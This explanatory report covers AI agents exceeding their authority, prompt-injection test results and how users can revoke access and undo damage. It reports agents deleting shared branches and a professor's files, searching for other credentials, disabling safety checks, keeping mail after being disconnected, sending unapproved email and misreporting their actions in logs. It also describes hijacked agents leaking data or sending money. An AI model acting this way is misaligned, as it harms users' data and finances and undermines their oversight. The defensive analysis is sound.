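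A user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent deleted branches from the shared online repository, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another agent ran into a login error and began searching settings files for other credentials. A third retried a failed software release with the safety check turned off. Other agents uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and tried to change the structure of a live database.

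These examples show that agents can go beyond their instructions while trying to finish legitimate work, but not how often they do. Anthropic also adapted some of them to illustrate what auto mode should block, so those examples don't independently test whether it would.

One widely reported incident is too uncertain to use as a test of any control. In September, Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026) reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) traces the story to one developer's Reddit post, which is no longer available.

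### Which controls would have worked

| Incident | Smaller grant | Approval prompt | Automatic review | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue's deleted mail | Yes, read-only mail | Yes, if the harness required it and she refused | Probably, unless it lost the instruction too | No |
| Mac's balances in Slack | Yes, no permission to post | Probably, if it showed the text and channel | Uncertain | Only if it separated the agents |
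| Meta's forum reply | Yes, read-only forum | Yes, if the engineer refused | Probably, as nobody asked for a post | No, unless it blocked posting |
| Anthropic's deleted branches | Yes, no deletion in the shared repository | Only if it made clear which branches would go | Anthropic designed auto mode to block this | Only if it blocked access to the repository |
| Anthropic's search for credentials | Yes, no access to other credentials | Uncertain, as a search can look routine | Anthropic designed auto mode to block this | Yes, if the credentials were outside it |

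Narrower permissions would have prevented every incident, but this is partly hindsight. It is easier to see which permission to remove after the agent has misused it. The user who wanted old branches deleted might have given the agent access to the shared repository because some of those branches were there.

*Authorization Drift* divides authority into four parts, and the extent of the task is usually the hardest to turn into a permission. Software can easily block a tool or end access after an hour, but an instruction to delete "old branches" leaves unclear which branches count as old.

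*Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) compares the problem to an engineer who can technically restart another team's service but hasn't been asked to. It covers agents that need broad permissions on shared systems and explicitly excludes agents tightly sandboxed to one task. A mail assistant asked to make suggestions can realistically be limited that way, but an agent that maintains a company's servers may need powers that it should rarely use.

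### From test runs to everyday tasks

The 19.2% rate comes from tasks that all contained a temptation, and the study removed the technical controls that might have blocked the agent. Many everyday requests contain no temptation, so the rate doesn't mean that one in five ordinary requests goes wrong.

Suppose someone gives an agent 30 tasks a week. At a rate of 19.2%, it would exceed its authority about six times a week. If only one task in 20 contained a comparable temptation, and the agent never exceeded its authority in the others, it would do so about once a month. The one-in-20 figure is invented, but it shows how much the result depends on the mix of tasks.

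The study may also miss some problems. It counted only the forbidden actions listed for each task, so other unauthorised actions wouldn't have affected the result. The researchers didn't test OpenClaw or persistent assistants, and each run lasted at most five minutes and 35 turns. Yue's agent lost its instruction while working through a large mailbox, and this kind of failure may be more common in longer sessions.

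Figures from everyday use don't show the share of ordinary tasks in which an agent exceeds its authority. OpenAI's automatic reviewer refused seven of 10,000 actions inside the company, but one task can involve hundreds of actions. Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with manual approval covered only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged.

News reports don't give that share either. Bonk's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* (2026) includes claims from bank sources that agents overreached, but to calculate a rate, the banks would also need to know how many agents had used customer accounts without causing trouble.

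### Whether newer models overreach less

Zhang and colleagues tested only one model from each company, so their study can't show whether overreach is declining from one generation of models to the next. But it gives some reason to doubt that greater ability alone will prevent overreach. Across the 24 combinations of model, reasoning level and harness, the share of tasks completed was unrelated to how often agents exceeded their authority. GLM 5.3 finished about 95% of its tasks but exceeded its authority most often.

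Agents can also exceed their authority without completing the task. When a user asked for this quarter's target figure, Gemini 3.8 Flash searched outside its assigned folder, opened a private finance file and ran out of steps before finishing.

Developers can still train models specifically for restraint, and newer models may have improved in ways this study couldn't measure. Anthropic described overeager behaviour in its published assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to SmarterArticles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted the only copy of a credentials file during a cleanup in *Overeager Coding Agents*, an earlier 2026 study led by Yubin Qu of Griffith University. The newer Claude Sonnet 5 exceeded its authority in 17.9% of runs in Zhang and colleagues' study, but the two studies used different tasks, so we can't tell from them whether Sonnet 5 is more careful than Sonnet 4.6.

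Newer models still make serious mistakes. The Tom's Hardware article *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that confused a developer's home directory with a temporary backup. We can't tell from one incident whether such mistakes are becoming rarer.

A fair comparison of successive models would use the same tasks, permissions and harness. Otherwise, a change in the harness could look like an improvement in the model, since the choice of harness alone shifted GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of overreach by about five percentage points. Even a real improvement might not reduce the number of incidents. If the rate halved while people gave their agents three times as many tasks, there would be 50% more incidents.

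## Can agents resist instructions hidden in what they read?

An agent that does more tasks reads more text written by strangers, and some of that text may contain instructions meant for the agent. This matters most to people who have granted broad access, because their agent can read a stranger's message, open private data and send it out, a combination Willison called the lethal trifecta. In a December 2025 post on its Atlas browser, OpenAI said such instructions might appear in places including emails, attachments, calendar invites, shared documents, forums and ordinary web pages. It warned that a hijacked agent could do much of what the user can do in a browser, including forwarding a sensitive email, sending money or deleting files in the cloud.

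Developers can't simply train a model to ignore every instruction it reads because, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, an agent has to follow a tool's documentation to use the tool. An agent asked to summarise a GitLab issue may also find that the issue depends on another and sensibly summarise both. Whether such a change is acceptable depends on who wrote the text that prompted it and how far it departs from the task. The researchers add that nobody can prove a language model will always tell acceptable changes from unacceptable ones. Evidence of how well models do this therefore has to come from tests.

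### The Trajectory Labs test

In July 2026 the testing company Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, compared Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex. It used 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would, outside the test, have led to an irreversible action such as leaking private data, committing fraud or phishing for a password. Anthropic published these results in August:

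| Agent | Mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, on average | All permission checks off | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access | 19.03% |

If the 0.09% covers the same three Claude models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. The models resisted nearly every attack without auto mode, so this test can't show how much auto mode adds. By contrast, about 137 of 720 attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded with full access, compared with 42 under Auto-review.

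The attacks had been tuned on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't among those tested. This could have favoured either company. Attacks that work on one Claude model may also work on its successors, but Anthropic may have trained those successors to resist whatever fooled Opus 4.7. Nobody tuned the attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol or on auto mode, so a determined attacker might succeed more often against either.

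Trajectory Labs also gave both agents the same browser tools, which it had built itself. It didn't test the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions, and Anthropic says the results should be read as measuring the underlying models. GPT-5.6 Sol was more vulnerable when it worked from screenshots of a browser than when its tools returned text. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the 5.83% may already have been out of date. The test covered only Claude Code and Codex, not Gemini.

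### What zero in 720 shows

A test in which every attack fails doesn't show that the true success rate is zero. If each attack independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all 720 fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>720</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.4%. A higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time, so 0.4% is the 95% upper bound.

But the ten runs of each scenario repeat the same attack, and a model that ignores a planted instruction once will probably ignore it again. If all ten runs of each scenario always had the same result, the test would contain only 72 independent trials, and the upper bound would rise to about 4%. The right upper bound is probably between the earlier figure and 4%, depending on how much the runs varied.

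The same problem affects the comparison with OpenAI. The 42 successes under Auto-review could have come from as few as five scenarios, and a gap of five scenarios in 72 could plausibly be due to chance. The 137 successes with full access must have come from at least 14 scenarios, so that gap is much harder to attribute to chance.

Both upper bounds apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. They don't cover an attacker who studies the agent and keeps revising the message.

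### Newer OpenAI models

GPT-6 Astra, the model behind dots, resists indirect attacks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks in the company's own test, compared with 96.23% for Sol. The failure rate therefore fell from about one attack in 27 to about one in 480.

The attacks came from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find weaknesses in its other models. OpenAI says its earlier models were highly vulnerable to GPT-Red, and that it used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The company continued this approach with Astra. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to the kinds of attack GPT-Red produces.

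Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI systems' resistance to attack, has a set of 1,810 attacks covering coding, tool use and computer use. An attacker with 15 tries had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding against Astra and a 27.0% chance against GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is smaller on this test. The 8.5% is far above the 0.21% partly because the attacker gets 15 tries.

OpenAI also tested dots with hostile email. In each of 100 runs, a dot received 334 ordinary messages and 166 attacks written by GPT-Red, which had information about the dot's task and its rules for asking the user's permission. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. In a second test, GPT-Red repeatedly rewrote one email based on the dot's response to the previous version. It made 2,638 attempts across 100 such chains of rewrites, and none succeeded.

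The successive attempts in a chain are closely related, so the 100 chains are a safer basis for an upper bound than the 2,638 attempts. With no successes in 100 chains, a persistent attacker of this kind could still succeed in up to about 3% of chains. In the bulk test, OpenAI found that dots often withheld a risky action and either told the user or asked them about it.

Not every GPT-6 model does as well. In another of OpenAI's tests, an agent doing a browsing task could come across a message board containing instructions to do things such as disclose private information. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the forbidden action in 52% of the runs where it found the board, GPT-6 Sol in 11% and Astra in none. GPT-6 Sol is the cheaper alternative to Astra, so a product that switches to it to save money could become easier to hijack. But cheaper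 models aren't always easier to hijack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives rates of 3.32% and 2.94% for the two smaller GPT-5.6 models, slightly below the 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Claude against an attacker who adapts

Anthropic tests its browser agents with an attacker that adapts to what the model does. Its older models did badly without safeguards. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that 31.5% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% succeeded with them.

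Anthropic found that Opus 5 reduced the attack success rate without safeguards to 3.70%. The rate was even lower for Sonnet 5, at 0.93%, but it was 29.7% for the more powerful Mythos 5, so greater ability doesn't guarantee greater resistance. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If each scenario counts as one trial, the upper bound on the success rate is about 2.3%. In this test, unlike the one by Trajectory Labs, the extra checks clearly contributed.

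These results are for the Claude 5 models. Anthropic has since published a system card for its 5.2 models, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, lists prompt injection among its subjects.

| Test | Agent | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, within 15 tries | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| | Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
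| Anthropic's browser test, adaptive attacker | Claude Opus 5, no safeguards | 3.70% |
| | Claude Opus 5, auto mode | 0% |
| OpenAI's email test, adaptive attacker | Dots with GPT-6 Astra | 0% |

The Gray Swan figures come from reports by two companies, which may have used different sets of attacks or different settings. The figures suggest that Claude is ahead but don't establish by how much. Mythos 5's rate also varied widely between tests, from 2.6% in one to 29.7% in the other.

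The contrast is even sharper for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which people emailed an OpenClaw agent running Opus 4.6 and tried to make it reveal a secret. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded. Yet in Anthropic's own tests on tasks performed through a screen, a single attempt against the same model succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, according to VentureBeat. The challenge involved only email and one secret, and the agent's instructions specifically told it never to reveal credentials because of an email, so the result may not carry over to a browser.

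VentureBeat also reports that the attacker's success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have reached 95% after only 15 attempts. Attacks evidently succeeded quickly in some situations but took many attempts in others.

### What the developers say about the remaining risk

OpenAI launched dots while it was still working on "known vulnerabilities". Human testers posing as colleagues, marketplaces or other agents had found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and how they asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation rules, which fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested. It judged the launch appropriate because many of the remaining attacks were hard to reproduce, and they usually needed a lot of preparation plus either a very permissive request from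 the user or advanced techniques across several services. The protections reduce the risk but don't eliminate it, and a user who tells a dot to handle everything without asking may be making the kind of permissive request that some attacks need.

The previous December, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and said it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", according to ITPro. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reached a similar conclusion that month and recommended making attacks less likely and less damaging, Gizmodo reported. Anthropic, writing about its browser extension with Claude Opus 4.5, said that even a 1% attack success rate was a meaningful risk and that no browser agent was immune.

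Attack success rates have fallen a great deal since those statements because developers trained their models to resist attacks and added checks. These measures make successful attacks rarer but don't rule them out, so the advice to limit the damage still applies.

### How a small rate adds up over a year

The risk to one user depends on how many attacks the agent reads and what share of them succeed. Most messages contain no attack, and mail providers filter out some that do. There is no good figure for how many attacks reach an ordinary person's agent, so the table below uses three invented frequencies. It assumes that attacks succeed independently of one another, at the rate measured in testing.

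The last column shows the largest grant a user could justify at each rate if they were willing to lose €10 a year on average. It assumes one attack a week, and that the user notices the first successful attack and disconnects the agent. The largest acceptable loss is therefore €10 divided by the yearly chance of a successful attack.

| Success rate per attack | One attack a month | One a week | One a day | Largest acceptable loss |
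|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.83% (GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review) | 51% | 96% | Almost 100% | €10 |
| 4% (upper bound for auto mode if repeats behave alike) | 39% | 88% | Almost 100% | €11 |
| 0.4% (upper bound for auto mode if attempts are independent) | 5% | 19% | 77% | €53 |
| 0.21% (GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's test) | 2% | 10% | 54% | €97 |
| 0.09% (Claude with checks off) | 1% | 5% | 28% | €220 |

The rates come from different tests, so the table doesn't rank the products. The true rates could also be far lower than the two upper bounds.

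Real attacks won't be independent either. Someone whose agent keeps meeting the same ineffective message faces less risk than the table suggests, as the results for Opus 4.6 indicate. But attackers can drop messages that fail and send one that works to everyone who uses the same product. If a million users each encountered one attack a year, a 0.09% success rate would mean 900 hijacked agents a year.

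### What size of grant each rate could justify

If several per cent of attacks succeed, an agent that meets one attack a week will probably follow at least one within a year. Its permissions should therefore be limited so that a successful attack can do almost no harm. For example, it could browse public pages without being signed in, or work on private files with no way to send anything out.

At 0.4%, the acceptable loss is €53, slightly too little to cover a €60 kettle. It is enough at 0.21% or 0.09%, so the user could reasonably let the agent make one purchase of that size without checking it, as long as the payment provider or other software enforces the limit.

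The harm from exposed email is harder to value in money. Some users would accept a 5% yearly chance that a stranger reads their shopping receipts, but few would for their medical results. At these lower rates, standing permission to read ordinary mail is easier to justify if the user has to approve every outgoing message and the agent has no other way to send data out. An attacker would then have to fool the user as well as the agent.

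An agent that can read the whole mailbox and write to anyone needs a far lower attack success rate. An attacker could use password reset links to get into other accounts, and the total loss might be €20,000. If there is one attack a week, keeping the average loss to €10 a year means that no more than about one attack in 100,000 can succeed. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would take roughly 310,000 independent attempts with no successes. OpenAI's bulk email test was about a twentieth of that size, even if each of its 16,600 attacks counts as independent. Requiring approval before the agent sends anything would reduce the possible loss without waiting for a test that large.

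## Can access be withdrawn and damage undone?

When an agent follows a hidden instruction or makes a mistake, its user has to limit the damage. *Revocation*, or withdrawing a grant so that the agent can no longer use it, is only part of that. The user may also want to stop the running task, end signed-in sessions, delete what the agent has copied, and reverse what it has done.

### Why one button can't do everything

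Suppose a dot is working on the kettle refund with a mail connector and a signed-in session on the shop's website, and the user disconnects the mailbox halfway through. The dot can no longer search the mail, but it can still act on the shop's website and may have kept a copy of the receipt. Any message it has sent is already in the shop's inbox. The session, the copy and the message are each stored in a different place, and some are outside OpenAI's control.

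| What the user wants | Where it has to happen | Control for dots | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the running task | The dot's computer at OpenAI | *Pause* | Connections, sessions, copies |
| End future access to an app | OpenAI and the app's provider | Disconnect the app | Anything the dot has already read |
| End a signed-in session | The cloud browser and the website | Clear the site's cookies | A saved login that the dot can ask to use again |
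| Delete copies and memories | OpenAI's storage | None for individual dot memories | What the dot remembers |
| Reverse an action | Whoever received it | None | The action's effects |

*Pause* is in a menu on the dot's profile, next to *Delete*. It can stop further steps, but it can't recall a request that the shop's server has already received. Voorhees notes that work in the cloud browser continues when the user's computer is off, so closing the laptop doesn't stop a dot. Summer Yue's agent, by contrast, was on a machine she could physically reach.

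Xcelcor gives separate instructions for pausing a dot and for signing it out of websites, so it is safest to assume that pausing leaves its sessions open. Xcelcor's guide doesn't explain what *Delete* removes, so it is also safer to end connections and sessions individually before deleting the dot.

### Disconnecting an account

An access token typically lasts about an hour, so a connector that uses OAuth often also holds a longer-lived *refresh token*, which lets it get new access tokens without asking the user again. When a user disconnects an account in the assistant's settings, the developer should delete both tokens and tell the mail provider to cancel them.

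The user can also remove the assistant on the mail provider's own page of connected apps. This is more reliable because the provider itself stops accepting the refresh token, whatever the agent's developer does. Even then, the last access token may work until it expires, up to an hour later, because some services check only that a token is genuine and hasn't expired, not whether the user has withdrawn it. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about remembered checks applies to this shortcut.

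Products also differ in what their own controls do. Perplexity says that reconnecting within an individual mail account doesn't fully reconnect its email assistant, and advises users to use *Disable* to be sure the assistant is completely disconnected.

### Sign-ins that outlast the task

After a user signs in, a website gives the browser a *cookie*, a small piece of data that the browser presents on later visits in place of the password. ChatGPT's cloud browser saves these cookies, but not the username and password. *What Is the ChatGPT Browser and How Does It Work?* describes signing in to a phone company's website in one chat, then opening a new chat and asking for the March invoice. ChatGPT opened the account without asking for another login.

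The website sets how long such a session lasts. A bank may end it after a few idle minutes, while a shop may keep it open for months. The user can end it sooner by opening *Settings*, then *Cloud browser*, and clearing the cookies for one site or all sites. OpenAI says this signs the browser out, and that future tasks needing the account will require a new sign-in.

Google and many other services let people end sessions on other devices, so Notebookcheck's claim that users can't sign the agent out from the website isn't true everywhere. Where a website offers this option, it is stronger than clearing a cookie, which removes only the cloud browser's copy. A stolen copy could keep working until the website ended the session.

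Removing the saved login is also a separate step. A user can disconnect 1Password in ChatGPT's settings, but that doesn't sign the dot out of a site it has already entered. Xcelcor found no help page for ChatGPT's own password manager, and so no instructions for removing a login stored there.

### What the agent remembers

*Is ChatGPT Safe?* (Carter, 2026) reports that OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days, with legal and safety exceptions. But a chatbot can store a conversation separately from the facts it has drawn from it. According to *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (Rojas, 2026), the memory ChatGPT has built from a deleted chat can remain for 30 more days. ChatGPT shows users a summary of what it remembers, but *How to see and delete what ChatGPT remembers about you* (Komando, 2026) warns that the summary may leave things out.

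Dots offer less control than that. A new dot starts with context from ChatGPT's memory, and the two continue to share memories. According to Xcelcor, OpenAI's help pages state that users currently can't see, edit or remove a dot's individual memories. Switching off ChatGPT's *Memory* setting ends the sharing, but the dot keeps what it already has.

So if a dot came across a medical result while looking for a receipt, the user has no way to check whether it remembered the result, or to remove only that. The gap also affects security, because users can't find and correct a bad instruction in the agent's memory. Zhang and colleagues' tests included an out-of-date instruction in memory as one of the temptations, and a planted instruction could end up there too.

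Google's Gemini is ahead here. In November it began offering a Memory summary, which Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, describes as a single window where users can see what Gemini has stored and have it forget particular details. The feature is officially for adults in the United States on a paid Google AI plan, but Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, reports that it also worked in a browser on a free account outside the country.

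These systems are hard to compare because companies don't describe them in a standard way. On 3 December, Mozilla proposed a template, the Agent Memory System Card, for documenting what an agent's memory does. Downes (2026) quotes its aim that people should be able to compare memory systems as they compare cars, in *Memory should be sovereign, and measurable*. The template is still a draft.

### The complaints about Instinct

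Early testers of Instinct, an invite-only agent from the startup Spear Street Technology, ran into several of these problems within days of each other. Instinct can connect to a user's mail, messages, calendar and screen. In August 2026, the AI product founder Claire Vo disconnected it from her Google account. Three hours later it sent her a summary of her inbox, according to the AI Incident Database's *Claire Vo* page.

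The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026) reports that when Vo asked about this, the bot replied that it had kept her emails in plain text for later searches. A bot's description of its own storage is weak evidence, for the same reason as the confession from Yue's agent. The timing is more informative. Google's access tokens normally last about an hour, so a leftover token probably doesn't explain a summary three hours later. Instinct either could still get new tokens or was using copies it had made earlier. If the summary had mentioned mail received after the disconnection, that would have suggested continuing access, but The AI Downside reports no such mention and says copies are the more likely explanation.

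Another tester, Peter Yang, said that Instinct wouldn't delete its records of his Gmail until the company added a deletion tool, which it did after the complaints became public. If the harness has no tool for deleting stored mail, the agent can't delete it, however clearly the user asks.

The investor Katie Jacobs Stanton complained that Instinct had sent what she called an innocuous email in her name without checking with her. She disconnected her mail, which prevented Instinct from sending more emails but didn't undo the one it had already sent.

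The company's terms gave it a "perpetual and irrevocable" licence to store, reproduce and modify users' material, including for training its models. Disconnecting an account therefore ended the company's access but not its licence to use what it had already collected. The company told the Wall Street Journal that it was taking the concerns seriously, and it revised its privacy policy on 26 August. Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026) says the company doesn't sell users' information but may use it to develop and improve its services, and asks people who disagree with future changes to stop using the product.

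These few people's accounts of an unfinished product show that deletion needs its own engineering, which a company can easily leave until after launch. We can't tell from them how common such failures are.

### William Baude's lecture notes

On 4 November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. When he came back, Claude had deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. Baude recovered the files through Dropbox. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that he told the story publicly to warn others.

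Dropbox keeps a folder identical on several computers, so syncing alone would have made things worse by copying the deletions to each of them. The notes survived because Dropbox also keeps earlier versions of changed or deleted files on its own servers for a while. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, attributes the recovery to the fact that Claude could not reach this version history.

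In other reported cases, the agent destroyed the backups too. Cross mentions an agent in the programming tool Cursor that reportedly deleted a company's live data and its backups after coming across a token for the company's infrastructure. In the unverified story of the 48,000 deleted files, the agent also wiped the project's Git history, a record of earlier versions that programmers often keep in the same folder as the code.

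A backup therefore protects against an agent only if the agent can't delete it. If someone gives an agent a Dropbox folder on a laptop and also signs it in to the Dropbox website, the agent may be able to reach the older versions too. Dropbox has long kept old versions for 30 days on its basic personal plans, so a professor who noticed the loss at the start of the next term might have been too late.

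The deletion was also avoidable. Renumbering pages requires changing files but not deleting them, and Anthropic's desktop agent has a folder setting that allows changes without deletion. The Claude model and program Baude used have not been publicly identified, so he may not have had that setting. Even with it, an agent may still be able to replace a file's contents with a blank page, in which case version history can restore the earlier contents.

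### Actions with no undo

Damage to files is easy to undo because a computer can restore an exact copy. Once an action reaches another person or company, undoing it usually depends on them.

| What the agent did | What can reverse it | When that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Changed or deleted a file | An earlier version stored elsewhere | The version has expired, or the agent deleted it too |
| Moved mail to the trash | Restoring it, within 30 days in Gmail | Someone has emptied the trash |
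| Bought a kettle | Cancelling or returning it | The shop doesn't accept returns |
| Booked a hotel for a fixed date | Cancelling, if the rate allows it | The rate is non-refundable |
| Sent a bank transfer | Asking the recipient to return it | The recipient refuses or can't be found |
| Sent a message | Nothing after delivery | Always |
| Disclosed a password | Changing the password | Someone has already used it |
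| Disclosed a medical result | Nothing | Always |

EU law gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases, so the kettle is easier to return there than in the United States, where this mostly depends on the shop. Bank transfers are much harder to reverse. An instant transfer in euros arrives within ten seconds, and the recipient can then move the money on. Whether anyone can recover the money doesn't determine who bears the loss.

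Developers can make some of these actions reversible by delaying them. Gmail's *Undo Send*, for example, holds a message for up to 30 seconds before sending it. A harness could similarly hold an agent's outgoing mail for an hour and show the user what was waiting. This would help only users who checked the queue in time. An hour's delay would hardly matter for a refund request, but a sign-in code that expires in ten minutes would be useless by the time it was sent.

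### Can a user find out what happened?

People have to know about an action before they can undo it. On 2 December, Dots gained an *Activity* view that lists what a dot is doing and has done. Selecting a task shows the steps the dot took. Xcelcor suggests checking the view once a week, which is often enough to notice an unwanted subscription but not to stop a transfer.

How much an ordinary user can reconstruct depends on the type of action. Messages are easiest to trace because a copy usually appears in the *Sent* folder. Purchases appear in the shop's order history and on the bank statement. Neither the agent nor its developer writes these records, so the user can compare them with the *Activity* view. Changes to files and calendars are harder to trace unless the service keeps a history.

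Reading leaves the least evidence. Consumer mail accounts generally list the connected apps and their permissions, but not the messages each app opened, which is the detail a user most needs after a suspected leak. The user has to rely on the agent's log, where an entry such as "searched the mailbox for a receipt" could mean that the agent read one message or 300.

A log's accuracy also depends on whether the harness or the model writes it. If the harness records each tool call as it happens, the log should be accurate even when the model makes mistakes. If the model writes its own summary of each step, the log can repeat those mistakes, as happened when the agent misreported the date it had clicked. An ideal log for the refund would come from the harness and list every message opened, the exact text sent and the recipient's address.

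Deleting a dot can protect the user's privacy, but someone who does so in alarm may lose the record of what it did. It makes more sense to pause the dot first, disconnect its accounts and sign it out, then save the relevant activity before deleting anything.

### The right to erasure

On 2 December OpenAI also extended dots to more plans in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, where people have legal rights over data they can't manage through the settings menu. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can ask a company for a copy of their personal data and, in many cases, require the company to erase it. The company normally has one month to respond and can extend this by two more for complex requests. ConductAtlas' *User Rights* page says OpenAI accepts requests to access, correct, delete or receive a copy of the data through its privacy portal.

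An access request may be the only way for a European user to learn what a dot remembers. It can also reveal other records that OpenAI collects under its European privacy policy, including the time of each request, the features people use and the actions they take.

The right to erasure applies only under certain conditions, such as when the company no longer needs the data, or when it relied on the person's consent and the person withdraws it. The company can keep data that it needs to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim. It can't refuse a valid request by citing a perpetual licence like Instinct's, because people can't sign this right away in a contract. In the United States, California and several other states have narrower deletion rights, but no federal law gives everyone a comparable right.

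Some data is also technically harder to erase. A company can delete a stored email from its database, but if it has already trained a model on that email, deleting the record doesn't change the model. Turning off training before connecting a mailbox is therefore more effective than asking for deletion later.

Asking the agent's developer to delete data does not delete what the agent has already sent to other people. If an agent sends a shop a bank statement by mistake, the user has to ask the shop separately to delete it, and the shop may still have to keep its record of the order for tax purposes. A fraudster who obtained the statement through a planted instruction is unlikely to delete it when asked.
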